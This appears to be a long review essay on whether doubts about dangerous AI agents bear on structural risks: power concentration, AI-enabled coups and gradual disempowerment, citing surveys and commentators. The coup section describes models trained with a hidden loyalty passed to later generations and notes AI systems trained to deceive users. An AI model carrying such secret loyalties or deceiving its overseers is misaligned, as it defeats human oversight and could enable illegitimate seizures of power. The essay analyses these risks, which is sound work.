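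Companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google own the data centres that other AI developers rent, so they earn money from the boom no matter who builds the best model. AI Now argues that they will gain from data centre construction even if the boom fails. It also points out that the main competitors had hardly changed in two years, although the market had seemed open to challengers in 2023. Microsoft backs one of those challengers, OpenAI, and Amazon backs another, Anthropic.

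The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna belong to the same camp. Their book *The AI Con* (2025) treats much of the talk about AI as hype that serves large technology companies. AI Now has continued its criticism. In *Down With the AI Overlords*, The Nation introduces a May 2026 interview with the institute's Sarah Myers West by saying that AI in its present form is all about consolidating power among a few oligarchs.

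This is good evidence that poor AI can shift power, but weaker evidence about how far the shift could go. A benefits office that wrongly refuses claims because of bad software gains power over the claimants, but it does not gain control of the state, let alone the kind of power that Hadshar calls extreme. AI Now itself calls the industry's power "vastly inflated, contingent, and poised for disruption" and describes the AI market as a bubble. Someone who expects the bubble to burst has some reason to doubt that the most extreme outcomes will happen, though the companies would still own the data centres.

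### Unreliable machines and a determined government

Marcus fears both the machines and the people who control them. He told Tech Policy Press that for a long time most of his work was just about the science, but that he has become more interested in the politics of AI and the people behind it. On the podcast Keen On America, he said that AGI would not come in 2027, and perhaps not by 2050, but that he was confident it would come by 2100, probably through a technology nobody has invented yet. He still argues, as he did in his book *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024), that governments urgently need to regulate existing AI.

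A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Defense Department) involved both fears. Anthropic, which had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, wanted assurances that nobody would use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the department wanted the models for all lawful purposes (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). In February 2026, after talks failed, the government declared the company a supply-chain risk. The department then began removing Claude from its systems and barred contractors from using it in their work for the department. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one such designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). In September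 an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

On 25 February, while the outcome was still open, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Code Red for Humanity?* that two things together had badly frightened him. The administration seemed ready to hold Anthropic "at gunpoint" until it could use the company's models however it liked, and the models, in his view, were nowhere near reliable enough for life-and-death decisions. He pointed to new research by Payne, who had run several language models through simulated nuclear crises. According to the news report Marcus relied on, the models chose the nuclear option in 95 percent of cases.

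That result is less alarming than it sounds, because a model playing a war game on its own is very different from an officer who asks a model for advice and then has to answer to other officers. But Marcus's argument does not really depend on it. He says that an unreliable system becomes much more dangerous when a powerful buyer can punish anyone who tries to limit its use. The technical danger he describes is also closer to accident than to agent risk, since he fears a machine that makes things up without a human checking it more than one with its own aims.

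The following day he also objected on democratic grounds, writing that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, by giving the company a deadline of the next afternoon, was cutting Congress out of a decision about surveillance and lethal weapons that no single cabinet member should make. This concern would remain even if the models were perfectly reliable, and it might grow, because a government could do much more with a surveillance system that worked.

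The court case also shows the opposite fear, that a private company might have too much control over the state. The appeals court majority said it had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But it held that the department could still reasonably fear that the company would alter Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and allowed under the contract. The dissenting judge, ABC News reported, did not think the law treats a contractor's honest and open enforcement of restrictions as that kind of risk.

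A supplier's refusal can protect the public from the state, but it can also give part of the state's power to a company nobody elected. Marcus worries mainly about the state, but his point about Congress applies to companies too. The September ruling settles whether the department may exclude one supplier on these grounds, but not what the military may do with a more compliant one. Every other AI company now knows what can happen to a supplier that refuses.

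### Competition as the safeguard

It is hard to find a prominent skeptic who dismisses both agent risk and structural risk. Even David Sacks, who declared on X in August 2025 that the "Doomer narratives were wrong", took the danger of concentrated power seriously in the same post. Sacks, an investor, was then the White House's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported his declaration, and Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted the full post with approval.

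Sacks saw the leading models scoring similarly and developing different strengths, while the companies kept overtaking one another. He considered this the opposite of a rapid take-off, in which the leading model improves itself, leaves its rivals behind and soon becomes a godlike superintelligence. He also argued that models were "still at zero" at setting their own objectives. He said they needed context and careful prompting, and that people had to check the results and repeat the process several times before it produced anything of value to a business. For the same reason, he thought predictions of mass job loss were overhyped.

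He then wrote that the most likely dystopia was "a marriage of corporate and state power", in which companies' safety teams would censor for the government. He thought this was harder with five strong American companies competing than with a monopoly, and he expected cheap open-source models to spread power further. He twice added that the situation could change, because the race was moving quickly and the market might shrink to a few firms once the investment boom ended. So he accepts that the danger is real but thinks competition was containing it in August 2025.

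Sacks's evidence counts against the idea that power will become concentrated through a single company with a runaway lead, but it bears much less on other routes to concentrated power. A government that wants to use AI against its citizens doesn't need to own the best model if it can buy a good one from any of five suppliers. Competition may even help it, because when one company refuses, as Anthropic did six months later, the others have a reason to take the contract. A defender of Sacks could fairly reply that the refusal was possible only because there were competing companies, and that a firm with plenty of other customers can afford to lose the Pentagon. Both points seem true, so competition probably does more to protect a company's freedom to refuse than to protect the public from what the government wanted.

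Competition also doesn't protect against gradual disempowerment, which can happen without a dominant company. Rivalry pushes firms to replace people. Sacks would presumably answer that this can't get far while models need so much prompting and checking. His reassurance therefore depends on the technical doubt and should weaken as models need less supervision.

A year later, Sacks attacked the regulation that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for. According to Fortune (2026), Sacks said that Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. This is consistent with Sacks's earlier post, because someone who thinks competition keeps power dispersed will tend to see a licensing office as a threat to that balance.

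Marc Andreessen, another investor, had made a similar case in 2023. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, he argued that AI is not alive and so has no wish to kill anyone, and that the owner of a new technology gets rich by selling it to as many people as possible, not by hoarding it. But he too worried about power, fearing that established companies would use safety rules to obtain a government-protected cartel. That year he also called AI "our alchemy, our Philosopher's Stone". *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) quotes the phrase as typical of writing that expects AGI to sweep away flawed human institutions and leave pure progress behind. Andreessen's argument about selling has some force against the idea that a few owners will keep AI's benefits to themselves. It has less force against LeCun's worry, because LeCun fears a company that sells an assistant to everyone on earth.

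### Welcoming the successors

Sutton is unusual among these skeptics because he talks directly about humans losing power to machines, and he mostly approves. In his September 2025 interview with Patel, he argued that succession to digital intelligence or AI-enhanced humans is inevitable. His argument has four steps: no government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant view of how to run the world; researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works; they won't stop at the human level; and over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

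This argument doesn't involve language models. If they are a dead end, as Sutton thinks, succession will have to wait for a better method, but he doesn't expect the wait to be very long. He had earlier estimated a 25% chance that something like AGI would arrive by 2030 and a 50% chance that it would by 2040, according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*.

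His first step is that nobody can coordinate well enough to stop the process, and his last is that whoever or whatever is most capable ends up with the resources. These steps come close to the case for gradual disempowerment. The last doesn't require the drive to dominate that LeCun and Zador dismiss, because more capable systems could accumulate influence by being more useful to whoever employs them.

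Sutton disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues about whether this would be bad. He describes four great stages of the universe, from dust to stars, then to planets and living things, and now to designed entities. He thinks people should be proud of bringing about the latest stage, and that they can choose whether to see the machines as their offspring or as strangers. He also thinks humanity's record is fairly poor and people should not feel entitled to run things forever because they were here first. Besides, most people have no say over nuclear weapons or governments even now.

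Patel accepted all four steps of Sutton's argument but did not find the conclusion comforting. He said that Nazis were human too, and nobody would be relaxed about handing power to a generation of them just because they were family. He compared Sutton, who is open to change, to a Russian in the 1900s who is tired of the tsar but ought to ask what will replace him. Although people disagree about what true morality is, Patel would like AI to have something like the integrity that parents try to teach their children, so that it refuses to take part in harm.

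Sutton's point about influence is his weakest. A person with one vote and an ordinary job has very little influence, but would still lose something if both stopped mattering. Even people with no say over nuclear weapons benefit when their government needs their work.

He did make one large concession, that change should be voluntary, not imposed. It is difficult to see how his argument leaves room for this. Every firm might freely choose to replace its staff and every customer might freely choose the cheaper service, and together they could produce a world that few of them would have voted for. If nobody can coordinate, as he claims in his first step, then nobody can refuse that outcome on everyone's behalf.

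Sutton fears central control. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, he wrote that the politics of AI parallels the politics of people, and that in both we should avoid central control based on fear and seek decentralised cooperation. At a conference in Edmonton in May 2025, he said the arguments for pausing AI, aligning it with people's goals or limiting its computing power were "eerily similar" to those for tariffs, economic sanctions and controls on speech, BetaKit reported. He admitted that people are often bad at cooperating. His fear of central control is in slight tension with his claim that succession is inevitable, since effective control could prevent it. Perhaps he thinks such control would do a lot of damage and fail anyway.

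### The gap around gradual disempowerment

Apart from Sutton and Patel, these skeptics nearly always describe the danger as some people, whether executives, officials or both, gaining power over others. So LeCun wants more platforms, Sacks wants more competitors, Marcus wants Congress to have more say, and AI Now wants workers and the public to have more control over how others use AI on them. AI Now comes nearest to the other danger, that people in general lose power, because it also objects to companies redesigning work so that human labour counts for less. Spreading power among more companies would not help much with that danger if all of them needed fewer people.

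This gap is understandable in people who doubt that AI will soon be able to replace most workers, but it means their statements give little direct guidance on gradual disempowerment. For example, LeCun ranks "concentration of power" above every other danger from AI without comparing it with a world in which people in general lose power and no company or government ends up in charge.

| Who | Doubt about agents | View of structural danger | Date |
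|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Language models lack understanding of the physical world; intelligence brings no drive to dominate | The biggest danger: a few firms control what people learn | 2023 to July 2026 |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | People can control AI without first aligning it; effects come slowly | More important than catastrophic risks, but unlikely to be existential | 2025 |
| AI Now Institute | AI often works badly; AGI is a myth that helps its sellers | Already under way, through institutions and technology companies | 2025 to 2026 |
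| Marcus | Current AI is unreliable; AGI may be decades away | Urgent: the state forces unreliable AI into weapons and surveillance | February 2026 |
| Sacks | No runaway leader; models don't set their own objectives | Real, but competition is containing it | August 2025 |
| Sutton | Language models don't learn from experience | Succession by AI is inevitable and mostly welcome; central control is the threat | May to September 2025 |

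## Do surveys show that the two kinds of doubt go together?

LeCun, Marcus and the other skeptics in the table are famous partly because they hold unusual views, so they may not represent less well-known people who share one of their doubts. A good survey could show whether people who doubt that current methods will produce dangerous agents also tend to doubt structural dangers. Several surveys have come close, but most asked about only one of the two doubts, or about "catastrophic risk" without saying what kind. The most useful evidence, from a study of just 22 people, suggests that someone can think an AI takeover very unlikely and still expect as much harm of other kinds as people who fear a takeover.

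### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people who work on or study AI. Most of the 1,090 people on the mailing list had written papers for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. About one in ten replied. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

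The answers formed two clusters. In one, which Field calls "AI as a controllable tool", people who expected future AIs to have no goals of their own also tended to think that we can always turn AI off and that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. In the other, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", people who expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control also tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

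These are clusters of opinions, and they don't divide people neatly into two camps. Field linked two opinions if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at a correlation of 0.25 one answer accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in the other. Also, 43 percent agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77 percent agreed that researchers should be concerned about them. If the same people rated both statements, at least a fifth of them agreed with both.

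The statement "Existing ML paradigms can produce AGI" is close to the view that paradigm skeptics reject. Field defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Only 27 percent agreed with the statement. It does not appear in Field's diagram of the strongest correlations, so doubt about current methods may not be central to either cluster. This is weak evidence, though, because the diagram also leaves out "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", which Field describes as highly correlated with other beliefs.

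Comparing occupations makes the doubts look more closely linked. On the five-point scale, people in industry were the most doubtful that existing methods can produce AGI (an average of 2.29) and the most inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated (3.57). AI safety researchers were the least inclined to either view (3.57 and 1.57). But academics were fairly close to industry, so the pattern depends heavily on the very few safety researchers. All their averages are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered these questions. Field found most of them through the Cambridge fellowship that supported the survey.

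Field suspects that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Among people who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than humans), 15 percent agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. But the causation could be reversed, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about how to supervise it.

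The larger problem is that a respondent who calls catastrophic risks overstated may be thinking only of rogue machines. Field asked people to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. One answered that people think the risk comes from rogue AI rather than from "slow structural harms to society that accumulate", such as growing inequality. Another considered "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways" more pressing than an evil AI. A third thought that neural networks could never produce AGI, but that people could certainly use AI where it doesn't belong, for example by letting it drive a vehicle directly. So at least one paradigm skeptic still worried about harm from AI, though of a kind closer to accident than to structural risk. Field published only a selection of these answers, so we can't tell from them how common any of these views are.

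### Takeover and other bad outcomes

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2024 study for the Forecasting Research Institute, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues deliberately brought together people who disagreed. Nine of the eleven skeptics were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The eleven concerned participants were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the two groups read the same background material, made forecasts and argued online. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

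The skeptics and the concerned participants hardly converged. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the team defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. By the end, the median skeptic gave this a 0.12 percent chance and the median concerned participant 20 percent. But when the team asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the median was 30 percent for skeptics and 40 percent for concerned participants. These outcomes included AI causing the world's population to fall by half, or causing well-being in the median country to drop below 4 on a ten-point scale, from about 5.7 at the time.

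Much of the remaining disagreement was about timing. The concerned group put most of the danger before 2100, giving it a median probability of 35 percent, compared with the skeptics' 7.6 percent. For the years from 2200 to 3023, the skeptics gave 20 percent and the concerned group gave 1 percent.

The thousand-year figures still combine extinction with other outcomes. In an appendix, Rosenberg and colleagues give separate forecasts for several outcomes by 2100, which come closest to a comparison of agent risk with structural danger.

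| Outcome by 2100 | Median skeptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI intentionally causes human extinction | 0.02% | 12% |
| Very low well-being, mainly because people use AI to do great harm, for example by creating a global surveillance state | 4% | 2% |
| Very low well-being, mainly because of misalignment, accidents, side effects or AI's decentralised effects on society | 2.5% | 1% |

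The skeptics gave both of the outcomes that don't involve extinction at least twice the probability that the concerned group did. This is partly because the outcomes were mutually exclusive and the concerned group put about a fifth of its probability on extinction or the death of half the population, which left less for the rest. But adjusting for this raises the concerned group's probability for the surveillance outcome only from 2 percent to about 2.5 percent. So in this small group, people who doubted an AI takeover did not also dismiss the danger of an AI-run surveillance state. The evidence on gradual disempowerment is weaker, because the last outcome in the table combines slow social effects with accidents and misaligned machines.

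Most of these skeptics, however, were not paradigm skeptics. The median skeptic gave a 90 percent chance that by 2100 people would develop AI that outperforms humans at thinking in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields, close to the concerned group's 88 percent. The skeptics mainly doubted that such an AI would acquire goals that led it to kill everyone, that it could do so easily, and that society would fail to respond in time. Two did say, much as LeCun does, that AI can learn only so much from text, and that they would change their views on AI's progress if it could learn from sensory data as people do. The skeptics also thought it much more likely than the concerned group did (20 percent against 4) that people would develop powerful AI but not use it widely, which sounds more like diffusion skepticism.

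The team also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining what happens in the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. These dates show when each group expected AI to become dominant, but not how much they feared disempowerment. Some participants didn't regard the change as necessarily bad. In a comment on *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (2024), the team's summary of the study, Ryan Greenblatt also wondered whether the change would include people deferring to AI advisers that really did represent their interests.

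### Concern about rulers and inequality

AI Impacts, a research group, has asked a much larger sample about structural dangers by name. In its 2023 survey, 1,345 AI researchers rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported that 73 percent chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and 71 percent did so for AI worsening inequality by disproportionately benefiting certain individuals. Only false information, such as deepfakes (86 percent), and the manipulation of public opinion (79 percent) clearly worried more of them. These figures are three years old, and AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024, according to its *FAQ*.

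The majorities are too large to consist only of people who think catastrophe is likely. Field, summarising the same survey, reports that roughly 40 percent of respondents put the chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI above 10 percent. If both figures hold for AI researchers in general, at least a third of them consider authoritarian control a serious concern but put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or less. They aren't necessarily skeptics, since someone who gives catastrophe a 9 percent chance is far more worried than the skeptics Rosenberg and colleagues recruited.

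Ratings of concern also don't measure probability alone. A researcher might rate their concern about authoritarian control as "extreme" because it seems likely, or because it seems unlikely but would be dreadful. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell these reasons apart.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked one panel for probabilities of both kinds of danger. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey from May and June 2026, experts considered a world of slow progress, in which AI is a capable assistant, and one of rapid progress, in which by 2030 it matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave a 2 percent chance with slow progress, and 10 percent with rapid progress, that by 2100 AI would cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of the world's population within five years.

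The panel also forecast how many of the ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040. The Economist Intelligence Unit's index currently counts two, China and Russia, and the median expert expected that number to stay about the same. But assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave about a 25 percent chance that two of today's large democracies would become authoritarian, bringing the count to four or more. Some of the more worried forecasters argued that rapid progress would strengthen the tools of surveillance, censorship and repression.

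The experts in the 2026 survey think that both dangers grow with AI's capabilities, while in Rosenberg and colleagues' study of 22 forecasters, the skeptics about takeover were if anything more worried about a surveillance state. These findings may be compatible, because the study compared people with different opinions, whereas the survey asked the same people to imagine different worlds. Someone can believe that a surveillance state becomes more likely as AI improves and still expect one from AI that never gets beyond a capable assistant. The survey's two scenarios are also about how fast AI improves by 2030, and a person could expect slow progress until then without thinking that current methods will fail.

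### Whether one fear displaces another

If people had a fixed amount of worry about AI, losing a fear of rogue machines might make them worry more about surveillance or job losses, and gaining that fear might make them worry less. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the second possibility in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. The first included 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June.

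Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI threatening humanity. Others read about harms already occurring or about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in the answers would reflect the headlines' content more than their tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

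Reading about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by roughly a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not reliably make them less worried about immediate harms. In the second experiment, their rating of how much those harms would matter fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. In the larger third experiment, the rating rose slightly, but this could easily be chance. Across all groups in that experiment, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and about equally serious.

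The experiments therefore count against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, at least in the few minutes after they read the news. They can't show whether a government or a funder with a limited budget behaves the same way, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, makes a similar point about funding and regulators' attention. Participants also read alarming news, not reassuring news. To find out whether paradigm skepticism makes people worry less about structural dangers, researchers would have to give participants an article arguing that language models will never become dangerous agents, and then ask them about surveillance and inequality.

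### The question a decisive survey would ask

Researchers could settle this by asking each respondent three questions. How likely is it that current AI methods, without a fundamentally new approach, will produce AI agents dangerous enough to escape human control by 2050? How likely is it that four or more of the ten largest economies will be authoritarian by then? How likely would that number of authoritarian economies be if you learned for certain that current methods will never produce such agents? A second version could replace authoritarian government with a measure closer to gradual disempowerment, perhaps a steep fall in the share of national income that people earn by working.

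Comparing the first two answers across many respondents would show whether the doubts go together. Comparing each person's second and third answers would show whether that person thinks one bears on the other, which is the difference between P(H) and P(H | S) from the first section. The two comparisons might give different results. Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that their skeptics tended to assume the world usually changes slowly. Someone who assumes this may give a low probability to every dramatic event, including dangerous agents and the fall of democracies, without thinking that the two are related.

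The survey should also ask separately how bad each outcome would be. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) uses one scale for the likelihood of extreme income inequality and another, from "negligible" to "catastrophic", for its impact. Conditional questions are harder, but people can answer them. Rosenberg and colleagues checked 647 sets of forecasts and, after asking for corrections, dropped only 13 as incoherent or implausible. Their participants were unusually practised or committed, though, and busy researchers might do worse.

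Getting a fair sample would probably be harder. When nine out of ten people ignore an invitation, as they did with Field's survey, those who reply may care more about AI safety than their colleagues do, or skeptics may have decided the subject isn't worth their time. Paying people to answer and following up with those who don't would help more than inviting more people.

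## Which structural dangers need capable AI agents, and which do not?

Surveys can show which opinions tend to go together, but not whether one is a good reason for another. Whether paradigm skepticism bears logically on structural danger depends on the assumptions about AI in the arguments for that danger.

Four arguments cover most of the structural dangers. They concern AI making other dangers worse, ownership of AI tools, coups that rely on AI, and gradual disempowerment. Roughly speaking, each danger in this list requires more capable AI than the one before. The order of the last two is debatable, because a coup requires exceptional ability in a few fields, while gradual disempowerment requires adequate ability in nearly all of them.

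### AI as an amplifier of other dangers

The least demanding argument is in Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen's *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of an existential risk factor, something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one itself. A war between great powers is the usual example, since it might push the countries involved towards nuclear or biological weapons. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that AI is already a risk factor because it changes how states, companies and citizens deal with one another and what people read and believe, which can leave a society more exposed to nuclear war, pandemics or climate change.

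AI could worsen a pandemic just by ranking social media posts. Companies use it to pick the posts that will keep people on the site, and these are often angry or misleading. People who have read many false claims about vaccines may then refuse vaccination when a deadlier disease arrives. Another pathway hardly depends on AI's abilities. Governments that expect AI to determine who dominates the world may race to build it, distrust one another and neglect other dangers, even if their expectation is wrong.

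Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen write that their pathways "do not presuppose hypothetical future AI capabilities", which is true of nearly all of them. One exception is a race in which developers skimp on safety until somebody builds a misaligned AGI. A paradigm skeptic can reject that pathway and keep the others. None of the five skeptical claims defeats the remaining pathways, not even the claim about slow adoption, since recommendation systems and facial recognition are already widely used.

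The argument is weaker on how large the effects are. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen make a plausible case that the pathways exist, but they don't show how much these add to the danger, and they deliberately say little about AI's benefits. Something that raised the chance of nuclear war by a thousandth would still count as a risk factor. Critics of the argument therefore need evidence about the size of the effects, and some of that evidence is reassuring. For example, Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, accepts that disinformation campaigns have plausibly had little effect on elections so far, though he thinks this could change.

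Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes how such harms might add up. On her accumulative hypothesis, smaller harms weaken a society until an event it would once have survived causes it to collapse beyond recovery. She compares this to an electrical grid, where the failure of one power station can bring down others. A disturbance in the economy can spread to politics and then to the military, and each new disturbance leaves society less able to deal with the next.

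The hypothesis doesn't require any particular level of AI capability, but her illustration of it assumes very capable systems. By 2040, nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025 have gone, and AI systems handle their own maintenance and optimisation. Botnets, which are networks of hijacked devices, have become agents themselves. The final collapse begins when an AI-driven attack hits power grids on three continents at once. A paradigm skeptic may doubt much of this, and a diffusion skeptic may say that it won't happen by 2040. They can reject the illustration and still accept the hypothesis, but without disruptions on this scale, there is less reason to think that the damage would add up to a collapse.

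Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or failing to recover. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when it disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. But the pandemic is mixed evidence for her view, because it showed how fast a shock can spread, yet most societies absorbed it.

Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, describes in more detail how the harms could make one another worse. In his model, AI causes several kinds of harm, which interact to produce a catastrophe much worse than the sum of the separate harms. They interact mainly because some harms reduce a society's ability to cope with others. If AI raises unemployment and inequality, unrest may weaken the state. Frequent cyberattacks would use up money and attention. Rich people who can pay for private hospitals have less reason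 to care when an attack closes a public one. Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what to do.

Bales grants a lot to people who doubt agent risk. He assumes that nobody builds an insatiable agent that would conquer the world to make more paperclips. In a footnote, he allows that tools with a human in charge may work better than independent agents because the agents are unreliable. Unreliability can also add to the danger, since accidents may increase if AI costs less than people but makes more mistakes. But he does assume that AI will do more and more tasks, many "to a level that equals or exceeds human performance", and that it will become central to the economy. Paradigm skeptics can question the first assumption, and diffusion skeptics can question the second.

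Bales also relaxes some of his starting assumptions when he explains how the harms could become an existential catastrophe. His model then requires almost as much from AI as the arguments about coups and disempowerment do. In one route to catastrophe, rulers gain lasting control with the help of autonomous armies. In another, powerful groups hand most of their decisions to AI because they would otherwise lose to groups that do.

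### Owning the tools

Power can also concentrate when some people own AI that others depend on, or can use better AI than anyone else. They use this advantage to gain money, information or influence, which helps them keep the advantage, until nobody can restrain them.

The early steps need only ordinary software. When Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen wrote in 2022, Amazon's doorbell company, Ring, had partnerships with more than 2,000 American police departments, and its employees had advised police on how to persuade hesitant residents to share their footage. Governments ranging from closed autocracies to advanced democracies were buying AI surveillance systems. Companies could also pressure governments. In 2021 Australia proposed to make Facebook and Google pay for news. Facebook responded by restricting Australian news outlets on its site, and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine.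 The two sides eventually reached an agreement, so this is evidence of bargaining power more than domination.

The route through wealth depends more on what AI can do. Bales points out that AI could reduce income from work relative to income from capital. This would increase inequality, because a fairly small group owns most of the capital. The effect grows with the amount of work AI can do, so each of the skeptics' doubts about ability, if correct, would make it smaller but not remove it. For example, a firm that automates a fifth of its work still shifts some income from its staff to its owners.

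Some people may also have access to AI that others lack. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, predicts that access will narrow. Rising costs may leave fewer companies able to build the best models, and those companies may let fewer of their people use the most dangerous abilities. Companies already used new models for months before releasing them, and their employees could use versions with few safety restrictions. A chief executive could demand an unrestricted version, arguing that it saves time.

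A few months' head start matters little if models improve steadily, but it could matter a great deal if the leading company's AI speeds up its own development, which is why the report treats that speedup as one of the main ways a company could get far ahead. The technical doubts matter here because if language models can't do original research well, rivals should keep catching up, much as Sacks observed in 2025.

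The argument therefore requires the owner's AI to be useful for gaining power and better than what other people have, but not to be good by any fixed standard. None of the skeptics' claims refutes this premise. LeCun and Zador's point that machines lack a drive to dominate is irrelevant because the owners can supply the ambition. But if the skeptics are right, there are limits to how much power owning AI brings. Facial recognition can help a police force find the organiser of a protest, but officers still have to make the arrest, and they sometimes refuse.

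### Replacing the people a coup depends on

Forethought's report is about what happens if that limit disappears. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and each of them can refuse to cooperate. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but coups are rare in mature democracies, because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. If AI could do the work of soldiers, officials and workers and obeyed one person, that person would no longer have to persuade them to cooperate.

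The report describes three ways to get into this position. A head of state could insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, with no clear rule about illegal orders. The head of an AI company could have its AI workforce build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models would pass the loyalty on to later ones, until an army unknowingly bought AI systems that had it. Or a few people could have sole access to superhuman skill at hacking, strategy and weapons design, and use it to take over the army's robots or secretly build their own.

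Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider AI that surpasses top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, including physical work, so that robots can fully replace soldiers. They say all three dangers need capabilities "much more advanced than they are today". But they don't assume that the AI has unwanted aims of its own, since a perfectly obedient system would be very useful to someone planning a coup.

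Several of the skeptics' claims, if true, would seriously weaken this argument. If LeCun is right that no robot can match a ten-year-old at ordinary physical tasks, and this stays true, robots will be poor at clearing a building or holding a street. Unreliability in unfamiliar cases may matter even more, because the plotters get one attempt, in circumstances nobody has fully rehearsed, against people who are trying to confuse the machines.

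AI models' inability to learn on the job matters less for seizing power than for keeping it. A coup may be over in days, so the attackers could manage with models whose weights don't change. Experience matters more when running a country for years without the cooperation of its officials.

Slow adoption would protect a country for a while against openly or secretly loyal military robots, because the army would have to deploy them widely before they became a threat. But Forethought's report predicts that rivalry between states will push armies to deploy them quickly. A secret build-up of weapons wouldn't depend on the army adopting anything, but it would need the most capable AI of all, since machines would have to design and manufacture the weapons with hardly any human help.

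The route through secret loyalty comes close to agent risk because the AI would have to hide an aim through careful testing, perhaps for years, and act on it at the right moment. This takes roughly the same skills as the scheming AI that many skeptics doubt will exist, although here a person chose the aim. Skeptics therefore have a reason to dismiss this route if they think language models will remain too inept for such deception, but not if they only think that machines won't form such aims by themselves. According to the report, researchers had already trained AI systems to deceive users about their intentions, but in April 2025 this deception was basic and easy to discover.

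The argument requires less than it seems to, for two reasons. First, plotters don't have to replace a whole army, because a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Second, an elected leader can remove the checks on their power step by step, without any robots. Governments often have legal powers that they don't fully use because they lack the staff. Cheap AI could search the tax returns of every donor to an opposition party for mistakes, and a few loyal officials could check the results. In the report's own story of an elected leader who does this, he also has superhuman political advice, but the simpler version doesn't seem to need it. So paradigm skepticism, though a good reason to doubt the robot coup, is a much weaker reason to doubt this kind of power grab.

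### A society that no longer needs its people

Gradual disempowerment doesn't require AI agents that plot against people. Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well now, partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. But these systems also can't run without people's work and thought, so they have to keep people alive, educated and reasonably willing to contribute. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society that could run without people.

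In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP, and pay for work has made up about 60 percent for over a century. Firms mostly produce what people want because people have money, and most people have money because they work. If AI does the work instead, the income goes to others, and firms have less reason to produce what most people want.

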